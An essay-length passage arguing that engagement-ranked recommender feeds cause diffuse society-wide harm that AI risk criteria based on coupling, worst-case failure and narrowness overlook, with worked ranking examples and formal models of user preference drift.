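# Diffuse aggregate harm from engagement-driven recommender systems and other narrow optimizers

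## Recommender systems and the idea of diffuse harm

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees, such as posts, videos, songs or products. According to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Amazon ran the first large, widely known online recommender system in the late 1990s, Netflix followed in 2000, and social media companies adopted them only in the 2010s. Most large social platforms now rank their feeds by predicted engagement, such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares. Critics say these feeds harm whole societies through billions of small interactions in which the software works as its makers intended. This criticism matters for AI policy because some proposals would exempt narrow systems (those built for one kind of task) from the strictest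 rules, and a feed ranker seems to be a clear example of one.

### How a feed chooses

When someone opens an app, the platform may have billions of items to choose from and a fraction of a second to choose. Scoring them all would take too long, so the system first makes a rough selection, a step engineers call candidate generation or retrieval. X (2026), formerly Twitter, describes its version in the notes to its published feed code. One component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches the rest of the platform by turning the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and picking the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and anything from muted accounts.

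*Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few hundred candidates usually remain at the late ranking stage of Instagram's feed, and *Connected Content Retriever* (Gupta, 2026) gives the same figure for LinkedIn.

For each post that passes the initial filtering, a larger model estimates how the user will respond. X's model outputs fifteen probabilities, including that the user will like the post, reply to it, linger on it, or report it. Instagram's models predict likes, comments, reshares, saves and time spent, among other things. The estimates are based on past behaviour, roughly on how similar users responded to similar posts. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a behavioural record covering over half a million videos.

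The platform then adds the predictions up. As Chen and colleagues write it, the score of a candidate c is

s(c) = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + w₃p₃(c) + …

where each p is the prediction for one kind of behaviour and each w is the weight the company gives that behaviour. Here is a small ranking with invented numbers. The weights are 1 for a click, 0.5 for each expected minute of watching, 12 for a comment and 8 for a share.

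| Post | Click | Minutes | Comment | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's holiday photographs | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A cookery video | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| A quarrel about a new cycle lane | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.50 |

The quarrel's score is 1 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 12 × 0.08 + 8 × 0.03 = 1.50, which puts it at the top of the feed even though the user is less likely to click on it than on either of the others. Nearly two thirds of the score comes from an 8% chance that she will comment, whether in a friendly or an angry way. If the company cuts the comment weight from 12 to 3, the cookery video leads with 0.89 and the quarrel falls to 0.78. If it keeps the old weights but adds a penalty of 100 for reports, a 1% chance that the user reports the quarrel lowers its score by 1 point and puts it last.

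Real weights can be just as lopsided. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reports how the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen read the ranking code that Twitter released in 2023. In his reading, a reply was worth 27 retweets, a reply that the author answered was worth 75, and a like was worth half a retweet. Those numbers went out of date almost at once, because Twitter had already changed the file by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, which adds that platforms often adjust such weights. X's 2026 notes give the formula and the signs of the weights (positive for likes and reposts, negative for blocks and reports) but not their values. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, doubts that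 releasing part of the code will make X's priorities clear.

After scoring items, the system makes some corrections. X, for instance, lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author so that one account does not fill the screen. The user's responses to what she sees then become training data. *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (Collins, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that Snapchat retrains one of its retrieval models every hour on new interactions. The model therefore learns partly from how people respond to items that the system itself showed them.

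### Why companies rank by engagement

Companies care about advertising revenue, whether people come back, and perhaps some civic goals, not about comments for their own sake. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, nobody has a good way to connect the choice of one post to outcomes months later. Engagement can be measured for every post within seconds, so companies use it as a proxy for those outcomes.

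Instagram's engineers account for longer-term goals when they set the weights. Chen and colleagues say that the company tunes the weights in live tests against a few headline metrics, and they name sessions and daily active users as the core measures of visiting and retention. So "optimizing for engagement" covers both the behaviour that the models predict for each post and users' habit of returning, which the company considers when choosing which version of the ranker it keeps.

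The proxy has changed over time, usually because an earlier one went wrong, so criticism that assumes every feed simply maximizes clicks is out of date. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, which led to many misleading thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) reports results for YouTube's ranking on a measure called "Online Satisfied Engagement", which suggests that the company now tries to measure more than raw attention.

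Recommender systems predict individual behavior poorly. Narayanan put the chance that a user engages with a given recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. He argues that the algorithms are still accurate in the aggregate and good at finding what will appeal to a large crowd or a particular niche. A ranker can therefore be wrong about almost every individual choice and still change what a population sees.

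### Language models inside the feed

Until recently, most parameters in a large recommender were in lookup tables with an entry for each item. Several companies have begun to replace parts of their recommenders with language models. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes YouTube's retrieval model, which is built from Google's Gemini. Engineers give each video a short code made of tokens, so that a watch history becomes a sequence the model can continue. They then train the model to produce the code of a video that the user went on to click. Snapchat does much the same with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. X's ranker uses a design ported from the language model Grok-1, and *GenRec* (2026) presents a language-model ranker at Netflix.

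Some systems go further and merge the stages. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes OneRec, from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, which replaces the whole sequence of retrieval and ranking with one generative model. Others keep the older design. Tencent's new production ranker borrows its architecture and training method from language models but still outputs a score for each item, according to *TGR* (2026).

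If a narrow system is one built for one kind of task, however well it does that task, I see no good reason to exclude these feeds.

Deployed recommenders built on language models show users only a ranked selection of items. However, He et al. report that the YouTube model can still write free text after its intermediate stage of training, so a rule based on the underlying model's abilities might classify it differently from a rule based on the deployed product. Most research on the harms of feeds concerns systems that predate the use of language models, for which this question hardly arises.

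This distinction may not last long. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a system that both makes and chooses personalised video advertisements. Meta (2025) told investors that it was merging three major AI systems into one that would "effectively run our family of apps and business".

Recommender systems reach very large numbers of people. Meta (2026) reported that an average of 3.64 billion people used its apps each day in September 2026, up 3% from a year earlier, though that count includes people who only send messages on WhatsApp. *OneMall* (2026) reports that Kuaishou has over 400 million daily users, and He and colleagues report that YouTube has billions of users. Meta's executives say it makes trillions of recommendations a day, and even one trillion would be about 275 per daily user. At this scale, companies act on effects too small for any user to notice. Snap, for example,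 launched its new retrieval model based on a 0.37% gain in viewing time.

### What diffuse aggregate harm means

Diffuse aggregate harm is large in total but consists of many effects, each too small or too indirect to count as an accident. Air pollution is a familiar example, since no doctor could trace an illness to one car journey. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a classification of society-wide risks from AI, lists pollution, mental illness and misinformation as harms that the creators of a technology may allow to happen. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who says that harm to society comes from the widespread, repetitive or accumulative character of a practice. She adds that such harm tends to appear late, which makes its cause hard to establish.

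Diffuse harm, unlike an accident, does not happen at a particular time and place, and every component of the system may pass its tests while the harm occurs. When an accident happens, such as a faulty update that switches off a feed's violence filter for an hour, engineers can find the fault, count the people who saw the violent footage and restore the filter.

Deliberate misuse involves someone who intends the result, such as a person who runs a thousand fake accounts to spread a rumour, and removing the accounts is at least a partial remedy. Misuse and ordinary ranking can also combine, as when propagandists supply posts that the ranker would have ranked highly anyway. Myanmar is the case that people usually cite. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse hides how a technology creates risk by shaping "the environment and incentives",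 a passage that *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) quotes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has a separate category, structural risks, for harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes stretch over long periods.

Diffuse harm also differs from a large harm to one person. A teenager may see hundreds of posts about self-harm and then injure herself. Her injury built up over many exposures, but it is severe and has a known victim, and a court can examine it. Diffuse harm is spread across many people, each of whom may lose a little sleep or trust a neighbour slightly less. The same feed could cause both kinds of harm, and lawsuits often mix them. In August 2026, Meta announced a settlement with 52 attorneys general over teen mental health, with payments of up to about $18.59 billion. The settlement does not establish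 how much harm the feeds caused or how many people they harmed.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give three reasons why diffuse harm is hard to detect. No striking event marks it. People bring existing problems to a platform, so a heavy user's loneliness may be a cause of her use rather than a result of it. Researchers also have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period, and any of these choices can produce an average that shows no harm even though one group is badly affected. Li and colleagues add that repeated exposure is not harmful in itself, and that anyone alleging harm must name an adverse outcome and test its link to use. Without that requirement, the claim would be impossible to refute, because even the absence of visible damage would be consistent with it.

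### The argument in four premises

The case against the exemption for narrow systems runs as follows.

1. An engagement-driven recommender is a narrow system.
2. Criteria built on coupling and local failure rate such a system as containable.
3. Engagement-driven recommenders have contributed to society-wide harm.
4. That harm came from normal operation, summed over many exposures.

Therefore the criteria miss a kind of harm that narrow systems can cause.

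Coupling here means how directly and quickly a change in one part of a system forces changes in others. A local failure is an identifiable malfunction whose consequences can be traced from one place and time. The argument is stronger than it may look because it needs only one sound example, but all four premises must hold for that same example. If the harm in some country came mainly from organised propaganda, a rule against misuse might have covered it, and the case is little evidence about criteria for narrow systems.

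The claim about normal operation is probably the hardest to establish. Narayanan attributes most of social media's problems to algorithms and human behaviour together, rather than to either alone. Blaming the ranking therefore requires estimating how much of the harm would have happened anyway under an alternative, such as a chronological feed. Simply adding up small effects can also mislead. In a simulation in his essay, cutting the chance that users see a post by 10% barely changed its reach, while cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold.

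Different evidence bears on each premise. The engineering papers support the claim that feeds are narrow. Whether the criteria would pass a feed depends on the wording of the proposals and on the theory of coupling behind them. Evidence on society-wide harm comes from investigations of mass violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia, experiments that change people's feeds, and studies of what happens when people leave a platform or when one spreads to new places. Formal models show how normal operation could produce such harm, and company documents and outside audits give evidence of what the rankers in use have favoured. The experiments also bear on normal operation because they can compare engagement ranking with an alternative, but they usually last a few months and leave the feeds of participants' friends unchanged.

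## Judging a recommender by coupling and worst-case failure

The argument's second premise is that a feed would count as containable under criteria based on coupling and local failure. That depends on what the criteria measure, and they come from work mostly about other machines.

### Perrow's two dimensions

The idea that coupling makes a system dangerous comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia article on the theory, starts with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of the four things that went wrong, but they interacted in ways nobody had foreseen, and over half of the reactor core melted. Perrow concluded that some systems will have such accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the design of the system,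 even if they are rare.

Interactive complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to normal accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. Feedback loops, shared connections and instruments that give only indirect information add to it. Perrow lists some practical signs of tight coupling: the process cannot wait, its steps have a fixed order, only one method will reach the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff.

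A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because a break in one part damages others in an easily understood way. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can retract a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that society should abandon, shrink or redesign some complex, tightly coupled systems in which one accident could kill hundreds of people or contaminate large areas of land.

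If the system is just the platform's software, a feed belongs near the university, among systems that are complex but loosely coupled. It is complex because its inner workings are hard to understand and it learns from its own effects. It is loosely coupled because a post can wait an hour without breaking anything, the ranker has plenty of other posts to choose from, and the company can fall back on a chronological feed if the ranker fails.

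Other researchers have since applied the theory to AI. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, warns that technologies that spread quickly across sectors or have to operate under competition can disrupt the arrangements that govern them. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, classify the AI of their day as complex but not tightly coupled, which also seems to describe a feed. They do so because few systems pass one model's output to another, though they expect this to change. Feeds already did this, since their retrieval models pass candidates to ranking models.

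Bianchi and colleagues add two dimensions to Perrow's: availability, which is how easily people can get hold of a system, and incompleteness, which means that the system works only up to some level of accuracy. These dimensions are useful for judging misuse and errors, but less useful for judging a ranker that does harm by predicting clicks well.

The same paper clearly states the opposing view, that no fatal risks are expected soon because AI systems specialize in individual tasks "which do not have violent outcomes". Yet its next paragraph mentions an automated system in India, itself extremely narrow, that denied food rations to a man who then starved.

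### What counts as an accident

Perrow's definition of an accident is stricter than the everyday one. It requires a failure in a subsystem or the whole system that damages more than one unit in a way that "disrupts the ongoing or future output of the system". *Ensuring Robust Military Operations and Combating Terrorism Using Accident Precursor Concepts* (Haimes, 2004) quotes this definition from the 1999 edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*.

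An engagement-ranked feed can harm its users without meeting any of these conditions. Suppose a ranker keeps ten million people up half an hour too late. It has done what its makers trained it to do, and no component has broken. It still delivers ranked pages of posts without interruption, and people are, if anything, consuming more of them.

Even an ordinary malfunction might not count as an accident. The *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents* written for an Ohio University course explains that Perrow sorts events by how far the disruption reaches. A disruption confined to one part or unit, such as a valve or steam generator, is usually only an incident. An update that switched off a feed's violence filter for an hour could well be an incident, however many people saw the violent footage.

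Perrow considers harm to people outside the plant. His four groups of victims are operators, other workers and users, bystanders, and future generations. But according to the Ohio University review, he leaves out "run-of-the-mill pollution" because his subject is accidents, not normal releases. The reviewer takes this to exclude the main damage from burning fossil fuels, which is diffuse and happens by design. Critics accuse feeds of causing harm that is also diffuse and by design. Perrow's theory doesn't rate such harm, so a system's place outside the dangerous corner of his chart doesn't show that it is safe.

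One way to bring feeds back into scope is to draw the system's boundary more widely. If the system is a country's public life, its output includes elections and civil peace, which a wave of mob violence certainly disrupts. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out in its abstract that one can always define a system so that a normal accident did or did not happen. A wider boundary would still leave the requirement of a failure, but Dulac and colleagues drop that requirement, noting that accidents can also result when components that work properly interact in unsafe ways.

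With both changes, a feed can cause an accident. But an accident still has to be an event, and a slow loss of trust or sleep may never produce one.

Perrow's closest example of this kind of harm is a story about a large reinsurance company that found it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring carefully. It cut its property inspectors, took on riskier buildings, and more than covered the extra losses with its trading gains, while the public suffered more fires and explosions. Perrow calls this the socialization of risk. The company succeeded by its own measure, much as a feed does when viewing time rises. But the harm still took the form of fires, which investigators can count and trace.

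### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre sorts AI by different properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is high in all three, and argues that governments should prevent it from being built. He proposes hard limits on computing power, and strict liability for developers of systems that combine all three properties, who would pay for harm even if nobody proved carelessness. He would offer safe harbors from this liability to encourage companies to build more limited and controllable systems, and would regulate in tiers, with "proportionate oversight" for weaker or more specialized systems.

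A feed clearly lacks generality, so it falls outside the strictest tier, but its place among the permitted systems is less clear. In *Engineering the future*, the ninth chapter of the essay, Aguirre says the least problematic systems have only one of the three properties. His examples are an auction bidding bot, a small language model, and the Go program AlphaGo, which he calls capable but narrow and very controllable. Systems with two of the properties carry more risk and "will require major efforts to manage".

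A large recommender arguably has two of these properties. It is very good at its task, and it is autonomous in the sense that it makes trillions of choices a day without a person approving any of them. But it makes no plans of its own, and engineers can change its weights whenever they like. Someone who takes autonomy to mean independent planning would group it with AlphaGo, even though AlphaGo's moves affect only a board game.

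The chapter also says that control should mean that people make the key decisions and that builders guarantee limits on what a system does autonomously. A guarantee is an estimate of the probability that something happens, plus a reason to believe the estimate. Engineers in other safety-critical fields publish figures such as the mean time between failures. A platform whose servers rarely fail could report an excellent figure of that kind, but it wouldn't show whether the feed makes people more hostile to one another. To guarantee a limit on that harm, the company would have to define the harm and estimate its probability, and hardly anyone agrees on how to do so.

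### Williams and Yampolskiy's schema

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turn Perrow's ideas into a schema that an analyst can fill in before anything goes wrong. The analyst starts by choosing a target, which is something the AI's output can affect. The choice is seldom obvious. In a chemical plant, the target could be the electrical signal from the controller, the valve, the flow of fluid through the valve, or the reaction downstream. The analyst therefore chooses several targets and repeats most of the scoring for each.

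Four fields describe whether people could step in before a fault does damage.

- Time delay is how long the AI takes to have a significant effect on the target, to the nearest order of magnitude.
- Observability runs from 0, a complete black box, to 5, a system whose workings anyone can follow.
- Human attention is how many hours a day someone monitors the system, or how long passes between checks.
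- Correctability runs from 0, where a fault is impossible to correct, to 5, where correcting it is trivial. It is high if operators can switch the AI off without disrupting anything or bring in a backup quickly.

Maximum damage is an upper limit on the harm a system could do. Analysts estimate it by imagining that a hostile person takes control of the component and does as much harm as possible. Williams and Yampolskiy expect real accidents to fall far below this limit, since most do not involve malice.

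They admit that the worst-case figure is very hard to predict. For a nuclear plant's cooling system, one analyst might say that the worst case is a lost day of production, because a backup exists. Another might say that the plant could lose its core, and a third that a meltdown could harm millions. They estimated the worst case for a robot vacuum cleaner at a few hundred dollars. In a footnote, they report that a similar robot had caught the hair of a woman asleep on her floor, and paramedics had to free her. They concede that this was more harm than they had thought possible.

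The last four fields are the inputs to two lookup tables. The first uses coupling and complexity to give the risk of a system accident, from low to catastrophic. When interactions are complex, the risk is catastrophic with tight coupling and medium with loose coupling. The second uses energy level and knowledge gap to give the size of the likely damage and the most distant group of victims, using Perrow's four groups. Energy level refers to physical energy, which is low for computers and household appliances, medium for small factories, and high for nuclear plants. The knowledge gap is the difference between how well people understand a technology and how widely they use it.

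A separate set of scales rates the AI itself for autonomy, complexity of goals, potential to escape its confines, and resemblance to a person. One level of the escape scale covers agents that technically achieve their goal through unexpected behaviour that nobody wanted. This fairly describes a ranker that learned to promote misleading thumbnails because people clicked on them, although the scale's own example is a genetic algorithm.

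### One feed, two targets

Williams and Yampolskiy mention recommendation algorithms as something the schema can classify, but they do not score one. The table below scores one video recommender for two targets. The entries are illustrative judgments, and another analyst might change several of them by a point or a level. Williams and Yampolskiy's worked examples fill in the first four fields once per system, but this table gives them separately for each target because how long a viewer takes to react has little to do with how long a society takes.

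| Field | One user's next video | A country's public debate |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Seconds | Months or years |
| Observability | 3 | 1 |
| Human attention | Hours a day, to averages only | Every few months |
| Correctability | 5 | 1 |
| Maximum damage | Up to one life | Many lives, or an election |
| Coupling | Low | Low to high |
| Complexity | Linear | Complex |
| Risk of a system accident | Low | Medium to catastrophic |
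| Energy level | Low | Low |
| Knowledge gap | Low | High |
| Likely damage and victims | Low, reaching users | Medium, reaching future generations |

If the recommender's target is the next video, it looks about as dangerous as a household appliance. A bad choice wastes a few seconds before the viewer swipes past it. Companies have two decades of practice at predicting what people will watch, and they can replace the ranker with a chronological feed in minutes. Only the maximum damage is alarming, because a hostile person in control of the recommender could send dangerous material to a viewer in crisis.

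In public debate, by contrast, switching the ranker off would not restore the trust people had lost in each other. Billions of people use feeds whose effects on politics researchers still dispute, so the knowledge gap is high. Coupling is the hardest entry to fill in. Newspapers, television and conversation give a country some slack, which suggests loose coupling and a medium risk. But when Williams and Yampolskiy scored Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016, they called interactions on a social network highly coupled and rated the risk catastrophic. The software is the same in both columns, and most of the difference comes from a choice the analyst makes before scoring.

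One of the schema's score-based recommendations fails for both targets. It calls for an oversight component if the time delay is very small and either observability or attention is poor, unless the effects are trivial. For the next video, the delay is small and nobody looks at individual choices, but a company could fairly call the effect of one video trivial. For public debate, the effects are not trivial, but the delay is too long for the rule to apply. A long delay helps in a chemical plant because operators have time to notice the problem, but with diffuse harm it may mean that nobody connects the effect with its cause.

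Other recommendations do change with the larger target. If significant damage to bystanders or future generations is possible, an ethics committee is "absolutely necessary". If the risk of a system accident is medium or higher, the advice is to reduce the complexity around the AI and centralize control. That is sensible for a factory, but for a country's public debate it could mean giving one company or ministry more say over what everyone reads. A narrower reading, in which only the ranker gets more supervision, is less troubling.

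Rating systems by physical energy also limits the result. Computers count as low energy, so no feed can score above medium for likely damage, whatever it does to a society. A small factory with well-understood machinery also scores medium. Tay was rated low for likely damage, and the only maximum damage listed was loss of reputation, apparently Microsoft's.

Williams and Yampolskiy say to choose targets on a wide variety of scales, so an analyst who follows the instructions should still find the larger target. But they also put the effects of AI on society and culture outside the scope of their paper. A company assessing its own feed could cite that exclusion and consider no target larger than the viewer's next video.

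Ceilings have the same weakness as targets. A low ceiling on the harm from each choice is little help in estimating the total when a system makes a trillion choices a day, because the effects may add up, cancel out or matter only past a threshold. The ceiling for the whole country does not settle the question either, because it describes the harm a saboteur could do with the ranker, while critics of feeds object to what happens when the owners run it as intended.

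### Would a better coupling test catch feeds?

Defenders of the criteria can reply that the low score for coupling is a mistake because feeds are tightly coupled to their users. A post can reach millions of people in an afternoon because each share leads to more views and more shares. The platform then retrains the model on users' reactions, sometimes within the hour.

This reply has some merit. In Narayanan's simulation, a modest change in a post's visibility could greatly change its reach. The score for Tay also supports it, though Williams and Yampolskiy assert that social networks are highly coupled without measuring the coupling.

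Retraining is weaker evidence of tight coupling than it seems, because the sources classify feedback loops differently. Perrow lists them as a sign of complexity, while Williams and Yampolskiy associate them with tight coupling. Under Perrow's classification, a platform that retrains every hour could be more complex than one that retrains every month without being more tightly coupled, unless the faster loop also removes slack.

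Diffuse harm can occur without speed or links between users, so a test that counted viral spread can miss it. Such a test would probably flag the large social feeds, and it would be well suited to a rumour that sets off violence within days, where speed is part of the danger. But suppose a video app has no sharing, no comments and a model that never retrains, so its users cannot influence one another. If its ranking still keeps each of them up half an hour too late, the total loss of sleep is as large as it would be on a social network.

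The remedies differ as well. The natural remedy for tight coupling is to add slack, for instance by slowing the spread of fast-moving posts, but that would not help the users of the imaginary app. Williams and Yampolskiy suggest that a person should have checked each of Tay's tweets before it went out. This would not work for a feed, because reviewing one trillion recommendations a day at one second each would take nearly 35 million people working eight-hour shifts. The reply therefore defends the coupling test for one kind of harm but not for the slow kind.

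### Criteria meant for loss of control

The other reply is that nobody claimed narrow systems were harmless. The criteria are meant to identify AI that people might be unable to control, so it is no objection that they don't cover other harms.

Aguirre's essay *Engineering the future* supports this. He writes that a tool is not inherently safe, only not inherently unsafe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Among the risks of the AI he would permit, he lists "personalized persuasion, attention capture, and manipulation", which he calls a significant threat. He says addictive feeds already rely heavily on AI and expects them to develop into content made for one person to consume compulsively. He also complains that AI has been directing people to the most polarizing material. His suggested remedies include rules on privacy, data rights and manipulation, and AI assistants with a duty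 of loyalty to their users.

So it would be unfair to cite feeds as a case that Aguirre missed. They are a better objection to two other claims. Williams and Yampolskiy quote an earlier paper by Yampolskiy which says that safety failures in narrow AI matter about as much as failures in general cybersecurity, and Bianchi and colleagues make a similar remark about specialized systems. Both infer from the narrowness of the task that the harm is limited, and feeds are a fair test of that inference.

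Aguirre's position has its own practical difficulty. He thinks permitted systems are probably manageable with enough will and coordination, but in the same chapter he says that society's failure to control the attention economy so far "does not bode well". Feeds are the permitted system the world has had the most practice managing, and by his own account that has gone badly. That doesn't mean feeds belong in the strictest tier. Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she must still prove that the product caused her injury, and when harm is diffuse, causation is usually harder to prove than carelessness. Losing the safe harbor might therefore change little for a platform.

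The lower tier matters more. Specialized systems would get "proportionate oversight", according to the summary of Aguirre's essay, but the summary includes no method for measuring their risk. Regulators could justify almost no oversight if they took the user's next video as the target, but a great deal if they took the country's public debate as the target and had evidence that the feed was affecting it.

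## Models of what engagement ranking does to users and creators

Formal models offer regulators concerned with a country's public debate several accounts of how a feed could damage it while working as designed. In these models, the ranker can infer incorrectly what people want, change what they want, or change what creators make for them. A model cannot show that this happens on a real platform, but it specifies what must be true of users, creators and software for the harm to occur.

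### When watching is a poor guide to wanting

A platform that treats longer viewing as a sign of happier users assumes that behaviour reveals preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question this assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host won't refill it.

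Their model divides each user into two selves. The impulsive self, which they call system 1, reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self, system 2, looks ahead, and they treat its preferences as the user's real ones. The model describes a session with four quantities.

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
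- q, or span, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- p, or moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1−q) items and gains v̄ − W from each. Once she has had enough, the impulsive self keeps her there for another p/(1−p) items on average. These are worth nothing to her and still cost W each. The expected session length T and the expected benefit S to the reflective self are therefore

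E[T] = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

E[S] = (v̄−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If the benefit would be negative, she does not open the app, and both figures are zero. The table below shows what happens to a user with W = 1, v̄ = 3 and q = 0.8 as the content becomes more moreish.

| Moreishness p | Items watched | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

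The platform can measure only viewing, the middle column. As moreishness rises, viewing triples while the user's benefit disappears, and then the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximizes engagement gives the user zero benefit.

The platform in this model wants to make users happy but sees only how long they stay. Suppose that sessions lengthen from five items to ten. The platform cannot tell from the session data which of two changes is responsible. The content may have become better at holding the reflective self's interest (q = 0.9, p = 0), in which case the user's benefit has risen from 10 to 20, or it may have become more moreish (q = 0.8, p = 5/6), in which case her benefit has fallen from 10 to 5.

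The same accounting works for single videos. Suppose each minute of viewing replaces something else worth one unit to the user. She watches a lesson on bicycle repair for 5 minutes and on reflection values each minute at 3, so she gains 10. She watches a compilation of celebrity quarrels for 12 minutes and values the first 2 minutes at 3 each and the other 10 at nothing, so she loses 6. A ranker that orders videos by expected watch time, and predicts hers perfectly, scores the lesson at 5 and the compilation at 12, so it selects the compilation.

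Engagement can be a good proxy for benefit to users. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging content differs from the most beneficial, the engaging content either is more moreish or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of lessons where one short video would have done. But if nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything has about the same value, ranking by engagement gives users nearly the best result available. They compare this to a host who keeps refilling a salad bowl. In mixed cases, moreish content is also more enjoyable, so engagement and benefit rise together for a while and then diverge.

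The model does not settle whether a given feed is more like chips or salad, which is an empirical question. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural data disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially in high-volume settings. If so, most feeds are more like chips than salad.

The model also gives the user little control once a session has begun, since she can leave only when her impulsive self is ready to stop. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) generalizes the model by letting the reflective self decide whether to engage with each recommendation, while the impulsive self decides for how long. Such a user could decline the celebrity quarrels before they start, but she would still stay too long whenever she accepted something that made her want more.

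### Loops between a ranker and its user

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that tastes stay fixed, but *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) models a user whose interests change with what she sees. Her interest in item a at time t is μₜ(a), where an item can also be a category such as football or politics. Her interests are degenerate if they can drift arbitrarily far from where they started, and strongly degenerate if they also never come back.

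In the simplest version, interest in an item that the system keeps showing follows the rule

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

where b is a constant drift and k is how strongly her present interest affects the next change. Take b as zero. If k is 0.01, her interest grows 2.7-fold over 100 showings. If k is −0.01, it falls to about 37% of its starting level. Whenever k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at a fixed value no matter how the system chooses items. Runaway interest therefore requires people whose appetite for a subject grows as they consume it. People who get bored are safe from this loop.

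Jiang and colleagues simulated a user whose interests could grow or shrink without limit. In each of 5,000 rounds, she saw 5 of 100 items, and the more an item interested her, the more likely she was to click on it. Each response changed her interest in that item by up to 0.01. For about half of the items, a click raised her interest and a non-click lowered it. At an interest level of 1, she had a 73% chance of clicking on such an item, so with the largest step her interest would rise by an average of about 0.005 each time she saw it, making the next click slightly more likely.

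The study compared five recommenders. One chose items at random, two had perfect knowledge of the user, and two used standard learning algorithms that balance trying new items against repeating successful ones. The user's interests drifted under all five, but most slowly under the random one. Under the other four, the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five items.

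Recommenders with perfect knowledge produced the fastest drift. Adding a little random noise to one of them made the drift faster still, because the noise helped it find the items whose appeal grew quickest. More noise slowed the drift. The best remedies in the simulation were continual random exploration and a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time. Large platforms have plenty of new posts, but if the loop works on categories, a thousand new videos about the same conspiracy theory would not help much.

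The simulation had one user, with no friends to influence her, and treated each item as unrelated to the others. Jiang and colleagues point out that nobody can observe interests directly, so researchers would need a good proxy to look for degeneration in real data.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people in a social network who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations so that their preferences don't change much. In earlier models of this kind, everything the feed showed influenced users.

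Narrowing may also look different for an individual than for a population. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes earlier findings that recommenders can widen the range of things each person tries while concentrating total demand. For example, ten people might each read a different local newspaper until a recommender introduces them all to the same two national papers. Each person then reads three papers instead of one, but if they divide their time equally among the three, the national papers get two thirds of all the reading. Whether this counts as more diversity depends on whether one measures it for each person or across the group. The 2026 paper warns that modelling choices strongly affect simulation results, and *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes online experiments on diversity as often having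 conflicting results.

Some researchers now simulate users with language models instead of hand-written rules. In one test in *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender offered 50 simulated users only action and horror films. The simulated users also rated 500 films chosen at random, and after more than 20 pages of scrolling they tended to give higher ratings to the genres they had seen most. The paper calls for further validation with other datasets. A language model's training text probably includes descriptions of people coming to like what they see often, so the simulated users might show this effect whether or not real viewers do.

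### Rankers that gain by changing people

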